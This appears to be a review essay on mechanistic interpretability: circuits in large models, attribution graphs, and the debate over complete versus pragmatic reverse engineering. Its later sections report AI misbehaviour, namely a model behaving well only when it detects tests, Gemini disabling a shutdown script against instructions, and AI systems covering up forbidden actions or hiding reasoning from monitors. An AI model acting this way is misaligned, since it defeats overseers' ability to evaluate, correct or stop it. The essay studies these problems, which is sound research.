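A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later MLP layers were enough to answer correctly. Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Some others respond when the first number is even. Each rule adds a little to the logit of the right answer, and their combined effect produces the answer.

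The researchers assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. Removing the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applies to from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered it less on other problems. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones it got right, so the errors didn't come from a shortage of rules. However, those neurons supported the right answer slightly less.

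Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons, and counted a neuron as a match if its activity overlapped enough with the rule. They acknowledge that this imposes human categories on the model. The classification shows that the neurons behave like simple rules, but doesn't explain why.

### Two paths to 95

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used transcoder features and an attribution graph to trace how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" leading to a feature for "a sum of about 92". The other finds the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to features for "ends in 5". Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the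 1, but the graph showed no sign of that method.

The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active outside arithmetic exercises. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year of publication. The journal's numbering counts from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the model adds the two digits. This is evidence that the model has a general component for adding digits and doesn't merely recall answers to sums. The researchers left open how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

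### Where the accounts conflict

These accounts partly describe the same computation at different levels. Suppose a late neuron reads the position of the sum on the circle of period 10 and outputs

ReLU(cos(2π(a+b−5)/10) − 0.9)

If the sum ends in 5, the cosine is 1 and the neuron outputs 0.1. If it ends in 4 or 6, the cosine is 0.81 and the neuron outputs nothing. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe this neuron as reading the helix, Nikankin and colleagues would call it a rule for sums ending in 5, and on Anthropic's graph it would be part of the last-digit path. Similarly, a neuron that reads a broad stretch of the period-100 circle would count as both a rule for a range of results and part of the approximate path. Anthropic's researchers see their two paths as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method.

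Researchers still disagree about whether these rules all depend on one shared representation of the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark think GPT-J builds such a representation first. They replaced the inputs to its most important neurons with values calculated from the helix formula, and the model kept about 75% of its original performance. That is too much for the helix to be incidental, but the model may also use other kinds of rules. Anthropic found some in Claude, such as features for numbers that begin with 95, which the circles don't describe. Kantamneni and Tegmark also say that the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

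The helix also explains addition and subtraction better than other arithmetic. On integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations, the helix preserved less of what the model uses than an approximation of the same size that doesn't assume circles. For those tasks, a collection of separate rules is the more complete explanation so far.

The one-layer network gave researchers the right idea to look for in large models, but its explanation only partly applies to them. Its five frequencies have no connection with decimal notation, whereas the periods in the language models clearly do. The formula that explains nearly everything in the small network covers only part of what the large ones do. The large-model results also depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. The models studied by Kantamneni and Tegmark and by Nikankin and colleagues store each of the numbers involved as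 a single token. Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into separate digits, so it must at least have some further method for combining them.

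## Analysing large models directly

Researchers knew to look for induction heads and circular representations of numbers in large models because they had first found them in small ones. Much of what a production model does has no known counterpart in a small model, so researchers have to find those mechanisms in the large model itself. They still use much of the 2021 framework, mostly with features in place of tokens.

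### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

In an early attempt at Google DeepMind, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads. The researchers gave it exam questions with four answers labelled A to D. They tried to explain how the model finds the letter that goes with the right answer, but not how it knows which answer is right. Smaller models fail at finding the letter. A 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla chose the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would, though it reached 32% when scored on the text of the answers. The large model scored 68% on letters.

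By holding the final normalisation fixed, Lieberum and colleagues could measure the direct effect of every head and MLP layer on the right letter in a single run. They found that 32 heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80% of the positive effect. When they copied the outputs of these 45 components from one question into another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer. The heads fell into four groups with blurred boundaries:

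- Correct-letter heads attend to the label of the right answer and copy it.
- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four labels.
- Single-letter heads attend mostly to one fixed letter.
- Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens and seem to strengthen information that is already there.

The correct-letter heads attend to a label such as "B", which comes before the text of its answer. The model can't use later words when it processes "B", so nothing stored there can depend on whether the answer that follows is right. It seems more likely that the model computes the answer first and the heads then look up its label. However, the model can store at a label whether the earlier answers were right, so a head could in principle work out the right letter from the keys alone. Other heads, called content gatherers, attend to the text of the right answer and move information about it to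 the final position, where the correct-letter heads use it in their queries. This is Q-composition, one of the three ways of combining heads described in 2021.

Lieberum and colleagues found it harder to establish what the correct-letter heads read. After subtracting averages, they could compress each head's queries and keys to three dimensions without loss. In this space, the keys of the four labels sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query points towards the corner of the right answer. They guessed that the corners stood for "first item in a list", "second item" and so on, and tested this by changing the labels. With random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed attention recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the labels 1 to 4, the model did badly at the task and the heads gave the labels almost no attention. The three dimensions therefore seem to encode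 partly a place in a list and partly the letters A to D.

The researchers also wrote the head's procedure as a short program that matches item numbers and copies a label. They warned that names such as "item number" are only approximately correct. They thought such code might be good enough for a coarse account of a circuit, but that predicting what the head would do with labels such as 1, 2, C and D would probably require the matrices themselves. The methods for finding the important heads worked at 70 billion parameters, but those for determining what the heads represent worked only in part.

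### Does size or attention design matter more?

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested the common expectation that circuits spread over more heads as models grow, using two model families with different types of attention. In Pythia models, every head has its own keys and values, while Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set to save memory. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to remove, starting with the most important, to destroy 80% of a model's performance on three tasks.

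| Model | Naming the right person | Induction | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The smallest Pythia model couldn't do the induction task. Venkatesh concludes that attention design predicts a circuit's concentration better than model size does. He also concludes that large production models, most of which share keys and values, may be easier to study than people assume.

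The first part fits the table, but, as Venkatesh acknowledges, the two families also differ in training data and tokenizer. The removals differ in size too, because disabling one shared set of keys and values in a Qwen model affects six or seven heads at once. In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive head for both names and facts is in the first layer, which feeds every later layer. Removing it may cripple the model in general, and the control experiments don't rule this out because they removed heads only from other layers. The counts also depend on the questions used. The figure of 93 heads for Pythia 6.9B comes from facts that all three Pythia models know. On the full set of facts that Pythia 6.9B knew, removing four heads was enough. The study is good evidence that circuits don't have to become more diffuse as models grow, but people may still be unable to explain a circuit that one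 removal can break.

### Circuit tracing, step by step

Whole heads and layers have many functions, which limits what we can learn by removing them. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) therefore uses transcoder features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed its method at Anthropic on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024.

They first train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to later layers as well as their own. The imitation of the MLP output at layer l is

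ŷ_l = Σ_(k ≤ l) W_dec^(k→l) a_k

where a_k lists the activations of the features that read at layer k. Models often strengthen the same signal in layer after layer, and a single cross-layer feature can stand for the whole chain. On one prompt this shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. Its reconstruction error was about 22%.

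The second step is to build a replacement model by substituting the features for all the MLP layers. Errors build up from layer to layer, so this model is only a rough copy. For the 18-layer model, the best version agreed with the original about the most likely next token in 50% of cases. (The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.)

Ameisen and colleagues then make the copy's output match the original model's exactly on one prompt. They run the original on that prompt, freeze its attention patterns and normalisation denominators, and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and position. The match is exact only because these corrections, called error nodes, contain everything the features fail to explain.

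With attention and normalisation frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier ones, which the researchers draw as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest outputs. The connection from feature s to feature t has the strength

(activation of s) × w(s→t)

where w(s→t) adds up all the paths from s to t through the residual stream and the heads' OV circuits. If features for "Dallas" and "state" contribute 3 and 1 to a "Texas" feature and an error node contributes −0.5, the Texas feature receives 3.5 before its nonlinearity.

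Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so researchers prune it before reading it, removing nodes and connections with little direct or indirect influence on the output. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 connections, while the share of the behaviour explained falls by about 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features and group those that play similar roles. Finally, they suppress or boost these groups in the original model to see whether it responds as the graph predicts.

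Much of this comes from the 2021 framework, including the frozen attention patterns, the sum over paths, the OV circuits and the virtual weights. Paths still end at each MLP layer, so the transcoder has to connect them. The transcoder, the error nodes and the pruning are later additions, and they introduce all the approximation.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

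The graph shows the two steps. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Features for "capital" activate others that make the model name a capital. Both groups activate features that favour "Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses "Texas", so the model uses both routes.

The researchers then intervened in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital. In the most specific test, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". The model's answer changed to "Sacramento".

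This last result is strong evidence that the "Texas" features carry the state from one step to the next, because merely memorising "Dallas" and "Austin" together would not explain the output "Sacramento". The effects on other features are weaker evidence, because the intervention method guarantees some of them. The researchers also often had to push features below zero to change the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is because the features capture only part of each mechanism, and the rest keeps working.

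### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they think they described only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms even in those.

Ameisen and colleagues measure the gap with two scores. In their example graph from the 18-layer model, 80% of the input to the nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output, came from features and tokens, and the rest came from error nodes. Only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt's tokens, because a path can begin at an error node several steps back. Both figures are for the graph before pruning.

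Unusual prompts can be much harder to analyse. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, it refused, but nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. This is a serious gap for safety work, which often deals with such prompts.

The graph can also be wrong about the parts it does cover. When the researchers disturbed the original model and its copy in the same way, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. And because the graph shows only active features, it misses cases where a feature being inactive matters. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why it confidently invents an answer, a researcher would have to notice that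 these features are off.

### Why a head attends where it does

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what an attention head moved but not why it attended to that position. For example, one prompt mentions visits to Aunt Sally and breaks off right after a second "Aunt", and Haiku continues it with "Sally". The graph shows only that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. The 2021 analysis of a two-layer model could explain more, since it showed that an induction head finds the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, which here is "Aunt".

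Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing half by expanding the attention score. The residual stream at each position is approximately a sum of features, so the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ_a Σ_b f_aᵀ W_QK f_b

Here f_a runs over the features at the current position and f_b over the features at the earlier position, and each feature is multiplied by its activation. The full formula also has bias and error terms. This is the QK circuit from 2021 with features in place of tokens.

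They also calculate how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph. This is impractical with transcoders because the number of routes through several heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They therefore use sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each connection spans only one layer, but they lose the simple linear connections through MLP layers that transcoders provide.

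In the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that copy "Sally" respond both to names in general and to "name of an aunt or uncle" features. Earlier heads add the aunt-or-uncle information at "Sally" by attending from first names to the titles before them. This is like the previous-token step of an induction circuit, except that the heads select a word by its type as well as its position. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested typical names for aunts. This required changing 3 to 10% of the model's heads, partly because other heads compensated. When they froze the other heads' attention, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

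In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attend to the right option because of features that mark an answer as correct. Suppressing these features at the right answer and adding them to another changed Haiku's choice. In Chinchilla, the last step seemed to be matching a position in a list, so the two models may use different methods. It remains unclear how Haiku decides that 1945 is correct, because error nodes hide the earlier steps.

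In another case, Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, which leads to "yes", and others do so when they don't, which leads to "no". The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question, but it doesn't seem to do this. Making the query represent "red" instead of "yellow" flipped the answer. The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The QK matrices of the first group have mostly positive eigenvalues, and those of the second have mostly negative ones. Elhage and colleagues used this kind of measure to recognise matching and copying in small models.

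The expansion explains attention scores but not attention itself, because the softmax makes the attention each token receives depend on the other tokens' scores. A head may attend to a token because all the others scored lower, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look for such cases by hand. Shlegeris raised the same problem about one-layer models.

Other researchers look for the few directions through which queries and keys match. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional signals that some parts of a model write and attention heads then read. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space shared by queries and keys into small, interpretable parts, including some for categories of words.

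### Knowing when to start a new line

The most detailed account of attention in Haiku concerns how the model predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. Suppose lines hold at most 50 characters, the current line has 42 and the next word has eight letters. With the space before it, the word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the right prediction is a line break. The model has to compute this from tokens, which don't show how many characters they contain.

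*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) began with an attribution graph that contained features for the width of earlier lines, the position in the current line, the number of characters left and the likely next word. Ten features represent the position, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. The ranges overlap because the features approximate a single curve. As the character count rises from 1 to 150, the average residual stream moves along a winding path that lies almost entirely in six dimensions. The bends keep different counts apart without using a separate dimension for each.

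The model doesn't store the count along a single straight line, but a standard test would have missed this. A linear formula can still predict the count from the residual stream, accounting for 98.5% of its variation.

To find out how much room is left, some heads compare the count with the line width. A simplified version with circles shows how. Let a count of c have the angle θc and a line width of w the angle θw. If a head's QK matrix rotates one circle by the angle θd before comparing them, the attention score is proportional to

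cos(θ(w − c − d))

The score is highest when exactly d characters remain. Haiku's curves are more complicated, but its heads still rotate one curve onto the other with an offset. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of how many characters remain. The model stores this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a simple linear rule can separate words that fit from words that don't.

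Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve by deleting its six dimensions at one early layer. This greatly raised the loss where a line break came next and had little effect elsewhere. When they replaced the count with one from a longer or shorter line, the line-break prediction changed accordingly. They also found character sequences that interfere with the heads and so disrupt the model's tracking of its position in the line.

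Describing the mechanism with curves is much simpler than listing features and their connections. But the approach took researchers a lot of time, and someone had to guess which quantity the features represented. It would be harder to apply to something less easily measured than a count. Researchers studying the tiny model with 331 million virtual weights suspected that they were describing a simple computation in the wrong units. The curves show that listing features does this in the large model, at least for one task.

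*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats the study on openly available models. Size alone did not determine how well a model predicted line breaks. Features again tracked position in the line, but the automatically written labels for these features often omitted their role in counting.

### From one prompt to all inputs

An attribution graph resembles a record of one run of a program. It shows which variables mattered on one prompt and what influenced them, but attention patterns, active features and errors differ on other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues ultimately want to find parts and connections that are valid for every input, and say their graphs fall short of this. Even a simple part of the program may not correspond to a single feature. They wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature active on all of them.

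The virtual weights between features stay the same for every prompt, so they are the obvious place to look for a general description, but interference makes them hard to interpret. In the 18-layer model, many of the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues got more readable results by multiplying each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together. However, this can make a tiny weight look important, and it misses features whose role is to keep another feature off. They had more success when they considered only features active on two-digit sums. Most of those connections made sense, but a description obtained this way covers only sums.

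The same problem affects heads. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) took heads that earlier studies had explained on one task and examined them on ordinary text. One head that helps measure line width also connects the pieces of long words and the pieces of years. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. It does this strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. The researchers found this limit by trying every year, and neither the attention patterns nor the features had indicated it.

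By contrast, the head that picks answers in multiple-choice questions had no multiple-choice questions among the texts that activated it most. It seems to retrieve whatever the model has marked as relevant and is about to mention, such as the label in a classification task or the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think the head probably does one general job, but they have not described that job precisely enough to test the description on every example.

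They came closer with a head that attends from a place to something that doesn't belong with it. They wrote 185 sentences of the form "five cities are all cities in a country", with one foreign city in each. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. In ordinary text the pattern was much harder to recognise. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. This is K-composition, as in an induction circuit. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

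## Deciding whether to aim for complete reverse engineering

Researchers can now explain how a large model places a line break or adds two digits, but each explanation takes a lot of work and covers a tiny part of the model. An interpretability team therefore has to choose between trying to explain the whole model and looking for partial answers to specific safety questions. Two of the best-known teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have moved towards partial answers.

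### The case for understanding everything

Elhage and colleagues observed that people keep discovering what a model can do, including harmful things, years after training it. In a passage that testingthewaters quotes, they hoped reverse engineering would offer a more systematic way to explain known safety problems, find new ones, and perhaps even anticipate the problems of powerful models that nobody has built yet. Tests of behaviour can't do this alone, because they cover only the situations someone thought to test.

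*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Leo Gao, 2025) gives two reasons for keeping this aim. Gao is first author on OpenAI's paper on sparse models but was giving a personal opinion.

One reason is that different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. A model that behaves well might have good aims, or it might be scheming (hiding its real aims until it can act on them). Gao compares experiments on outputs to print statements, which show programmers a few values as a program runs. Mechanistic understanding is more like a debugger, which lets programmers inspect the running program directly and often shows that several of their assumptions were wrong.

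The other reason is that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones. Someone who knows why a safety method works can better judge whether it will keep working on those systems. Gao compares relying on a method without knowing why it works to changing a program's settings until a bug disappears, with no idea when it might come back.

Gao also thinks researchers can measure progress. They can replace a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations and check whether the model still performs well, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has thought of, so for now researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao suggests working up through small models, because building a fully interpretable model on the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, would teach researchers how to make an interpretable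 GPT-2.

Gao cites much smaller circuits as evidence of progress. About six channels and neurons in a sparse model can explain a behaviour roughly as complex as naming the right person, which took 26 whole attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Gao concedes that comparing a specially trained model with an ordinary one is harder, but guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models. Gao also says that randomly chosen neurons and connections in the sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits, which is a bigger problem for complete reverse engineering.

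Researchers at Goodfire are optimistic because they now find ordinary neurons readable. Cammarata hopes this will let large numbers of AI agents make rapid progress by running ordinary experiments. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* predicts researchers can build the tools they need before superintelligent models are in wide use. But even if every neuron is readable, researchers still have to explain how the neurons work together.

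### Why Google DeepMind's team changed its aim

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues said in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team no longer aimed at complete reverse engineering. They now start with a problem that matters for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, then look for a proxy task they can measure on current models that would indicate progress on that problem. They try the simplest methods first.

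In the first case, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a rate of 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then computed a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. They took the difference in activations between a prompt about being in a test and a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this vector, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that the field's long pursuit of near-complete understanding had been no use here. Subtracting the vector only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate may not be 8%.

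The second case is the team's own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up most of 2024. At first they measured progress by how accurately a limited number of active features could reproduce a model's activations. Nanda says he learned little this way, because it wasn't clear how much a better score mattered. They learned more by trying the features on practical tasks. Classifiers built from a few readable features generally didn't work better on unfamiliar data, contrary to what the team had expected. Simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Sparse autoencoders were good at revealing things researchers hadn't thought to look for, such as features that show whether a model can recall facts about a particular person or thing.

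In the third case, models solving maths problems learned that they would be shut down before finishing. They sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the researchers had explicitly asked them to allow the shutdown. The team investigated this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro without examining the model's internals. They read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt said that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

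Google DeepMind's team also lists obstacles that make near-complete reverse engineering look far out of reach:

- Superposition can extend across layers.
- Other parts of a model compensate when researchers remove one.
- Learned features reproduce activations with substantial errors, which show no sign of going away.
- Much important behaviour now develops over long reasoning, conversations and the use of tools, so explaining single predictions isn't enough.
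- Models designed to be readable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the leading ones.

Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. The team is more cautious in its post, calling ambitious work one bet among several and arguing only that an additional researcher is more likely to have an impact through practical tasks. The team also asks for a stronger justification for studying toy models or GPT-2 Small, because the results may reflect quirks that don't generalise.

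*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, argues that this approach selects for the wrong research. Researchers who study a model's internals use resource-intensive tools, and others then compare their results with simpler methods that need far fewer resources and none of those tools. The work that wins this comparison survives, but it may not be the work that produces understanding. Google DeepMind's team acknowledges a related danger, that a good score on a proxy task can mislead. For example, a lie detector might do well on a benchmark by catching only models that openly write that they should lie.

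### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

A year later, the team that had produced the 2021 framework announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

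DeepMind's team had been disappointed by progress on reverse engineering, whereas Lindsey emphasises that the models have changed. They do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people may catch fewer problems by reading what the models write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating these incidents often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

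Basic research continues alongside this work. Lindsey describes it as the science of how models think and generalise, and says some of it is at other levels of abstraction. Anthropic's page about the team gives the example of an internal workspace that holds thoughts that don't appear in the model's output. The company has continued to publish on detailed mechanisms. In August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still described reading a network like a computer program as an ambitious hope for the field.

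One of the new tools shows what the team gains and gives up. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. When Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions can be false or hard to read, and the researchers checked their findings with other methods. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the description may include thoughts the activation doesn't encode.

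Anthropic appears to share some of this caution. According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese article about the update, the company doesn't yet consider methods that inspect activations reliable enough to be its main defence, though they can catch problems that other monitoring misses.

### Does a short enough explanation exist?

Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He and Laura Hiscott had set out his reasons seven months earlier in an AI Frontiers article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025). The article compares AI models to other complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule,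 and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that the terabytes of weights in a leading model can be reduced to an explanation people can keep in mind, ideally about a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a much smaller model could presumably do the same job. Any summary also leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They therefore recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Researchers have used it to make models more honest and more resistant to attacks.

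However, a paragraph is too strict a requirement. Programmers can't keep a large program in mind either, but they can answer questions about it by reading the relevant part. A sceptic commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* anticipates this reply and argues that being certain of an answer about one part of a model also requires showing that nothing hidden elsewhere invalidates it, which means knowing all the details. If people accept good approximate arguments instead, the sceptic sees little difference between the ambitious approach and the pragmatic one.

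Studying parts and studying higher-level patterns are also less distinct than Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest. The curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters is a higher-level pattern, but researchers found it by starting from individual features. Another commenter on Gao's post suggests there may be a mechanistic explanation for each relevant input but none that covers them all.

Sceptics should become more hopeful if someone explains an entire language model, even a tiny one, using far fewer numbers than its weights contain, and the explanation passes a strict test that includes rare inputs. A good model to try this on would be the one-layer model that still needed 50 million virtual weights after pruning. Supporters of complete reverse engineering should worry if no one has explained ARC's 432-parameter network after years of serious effort, because the network is too small for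 its size to explain the failure.

### Is partial understanding enough?

Anthropic needed only a crude method to make its tests of Sonnet 4.5 useful again. Gao answers that many pragmatic methods will definitely fail at some point, and that their users are just hoping they last long enough. A supporter commenting on Gao's post says this could happen because developers who use a signal from inside a model to decide how to train it or which version to keep also favour models whose problems don't show up in that signal. Someone else adds that, in the worst case, a model could encrypt its thoughts so that monitors couldn't read them.

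The supporter expects deeper understanding to hold up better, because developers could correct the cause of a problem instead of suppressing its symptoms. This is plausible, but further training can change a model in ways that an explanation doesn't cover. In one case, a small retrained model bypassed the readable programs installed in it.

Partial understanding of a model can also reveal that a safety measure only appears to work. Shone and Dunlap examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and studying individual neurons helped show how.

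Auditing games would be a fair way to compare the two approaches. One group trains a hidden goal into a model, and another tries to find it. The first group could also train the model to avoid detection. If simple methods then failed while detailed mechanistic ones still worked, DeepMind's team would have reason to reconsider. If simple methods kept working over several generations of models, the case for complete reverse engineering would be much weaker.

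### Can AI agents do the work?

If each circuit takes a researcher a day, nobody can explain a large model by hand. AI agents could make it practical. Google DeepMind's team reported in 2025 that researchers had made some investigations systematic enough for agents to carry out. At Goodfire, Tigges and colleagues had agents experiment on neurons and describe them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents using their tool outperformed comparison methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. According to Sina, Anthropic's agents have made initial progress in locating the parts of a model involved in some alignment problems.

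Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, compared AI agents directly with people on a related task. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start didn't improve their results.

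Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because public benchmarks can show whether a fix works. Explanations of a model's internals are much harder to check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Similarly, many interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and agents could generate thousands of these false findings.

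Producing many explanations with agents is useful only if the explanations are correct. Researchers could test this by giving agents a mixture of trained networks, random networks and networks compiled from known programs, without saying which is which. If the agents recovered the known programs and reported no learned mechanism in the random networks, people who doubt that agents make complete reverse engineering more feasible would have reason to reconsider. If the agents gave equally confident explanations for all the networks, using more agents wouldn't help.

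Even if the explanations are correct, there might be too many for people to use without help from other AI systems. The sceptic who commented on Gao's post wouldn't count understanding that depends on this help as full human understanding. For safety, it may be enough that people can check the answers they rely on.

### Is there time?

Google DeepMind's team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years. It would prefer research with quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it expects long-term progress to come through shorter steps. The supporter in the comments on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* also looks about ten years ahead, but would call a line of research promising if a great deal of AI labour could help it lead somewhere in that time. Work done now could prepare for that automation.

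A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to limiting science to plans likely to work within ten years, arguing that Newton and Darwin might have achieved less under that limit and could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replies that nearly all progress comes from incremental work, which can greatly reduce the risks from AI without solving the whole problem. The historical examples are weak evidence because people remember the curious researchers whose work succeeded and forget the others.

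The time left for complete reverse engineering depends mostly on how fast AI advances, but the speed of the research matters too. Gao's interpretable GPT-1 is a useful milestone for judging that speed. If researchers reached it within two or three years, with an explanation that passed strict tests, a ten-year plan would look realistic. If by then they could still explain only selected behaviours in models of that size, a team that expects AGI soon would have good reason to work on something else.

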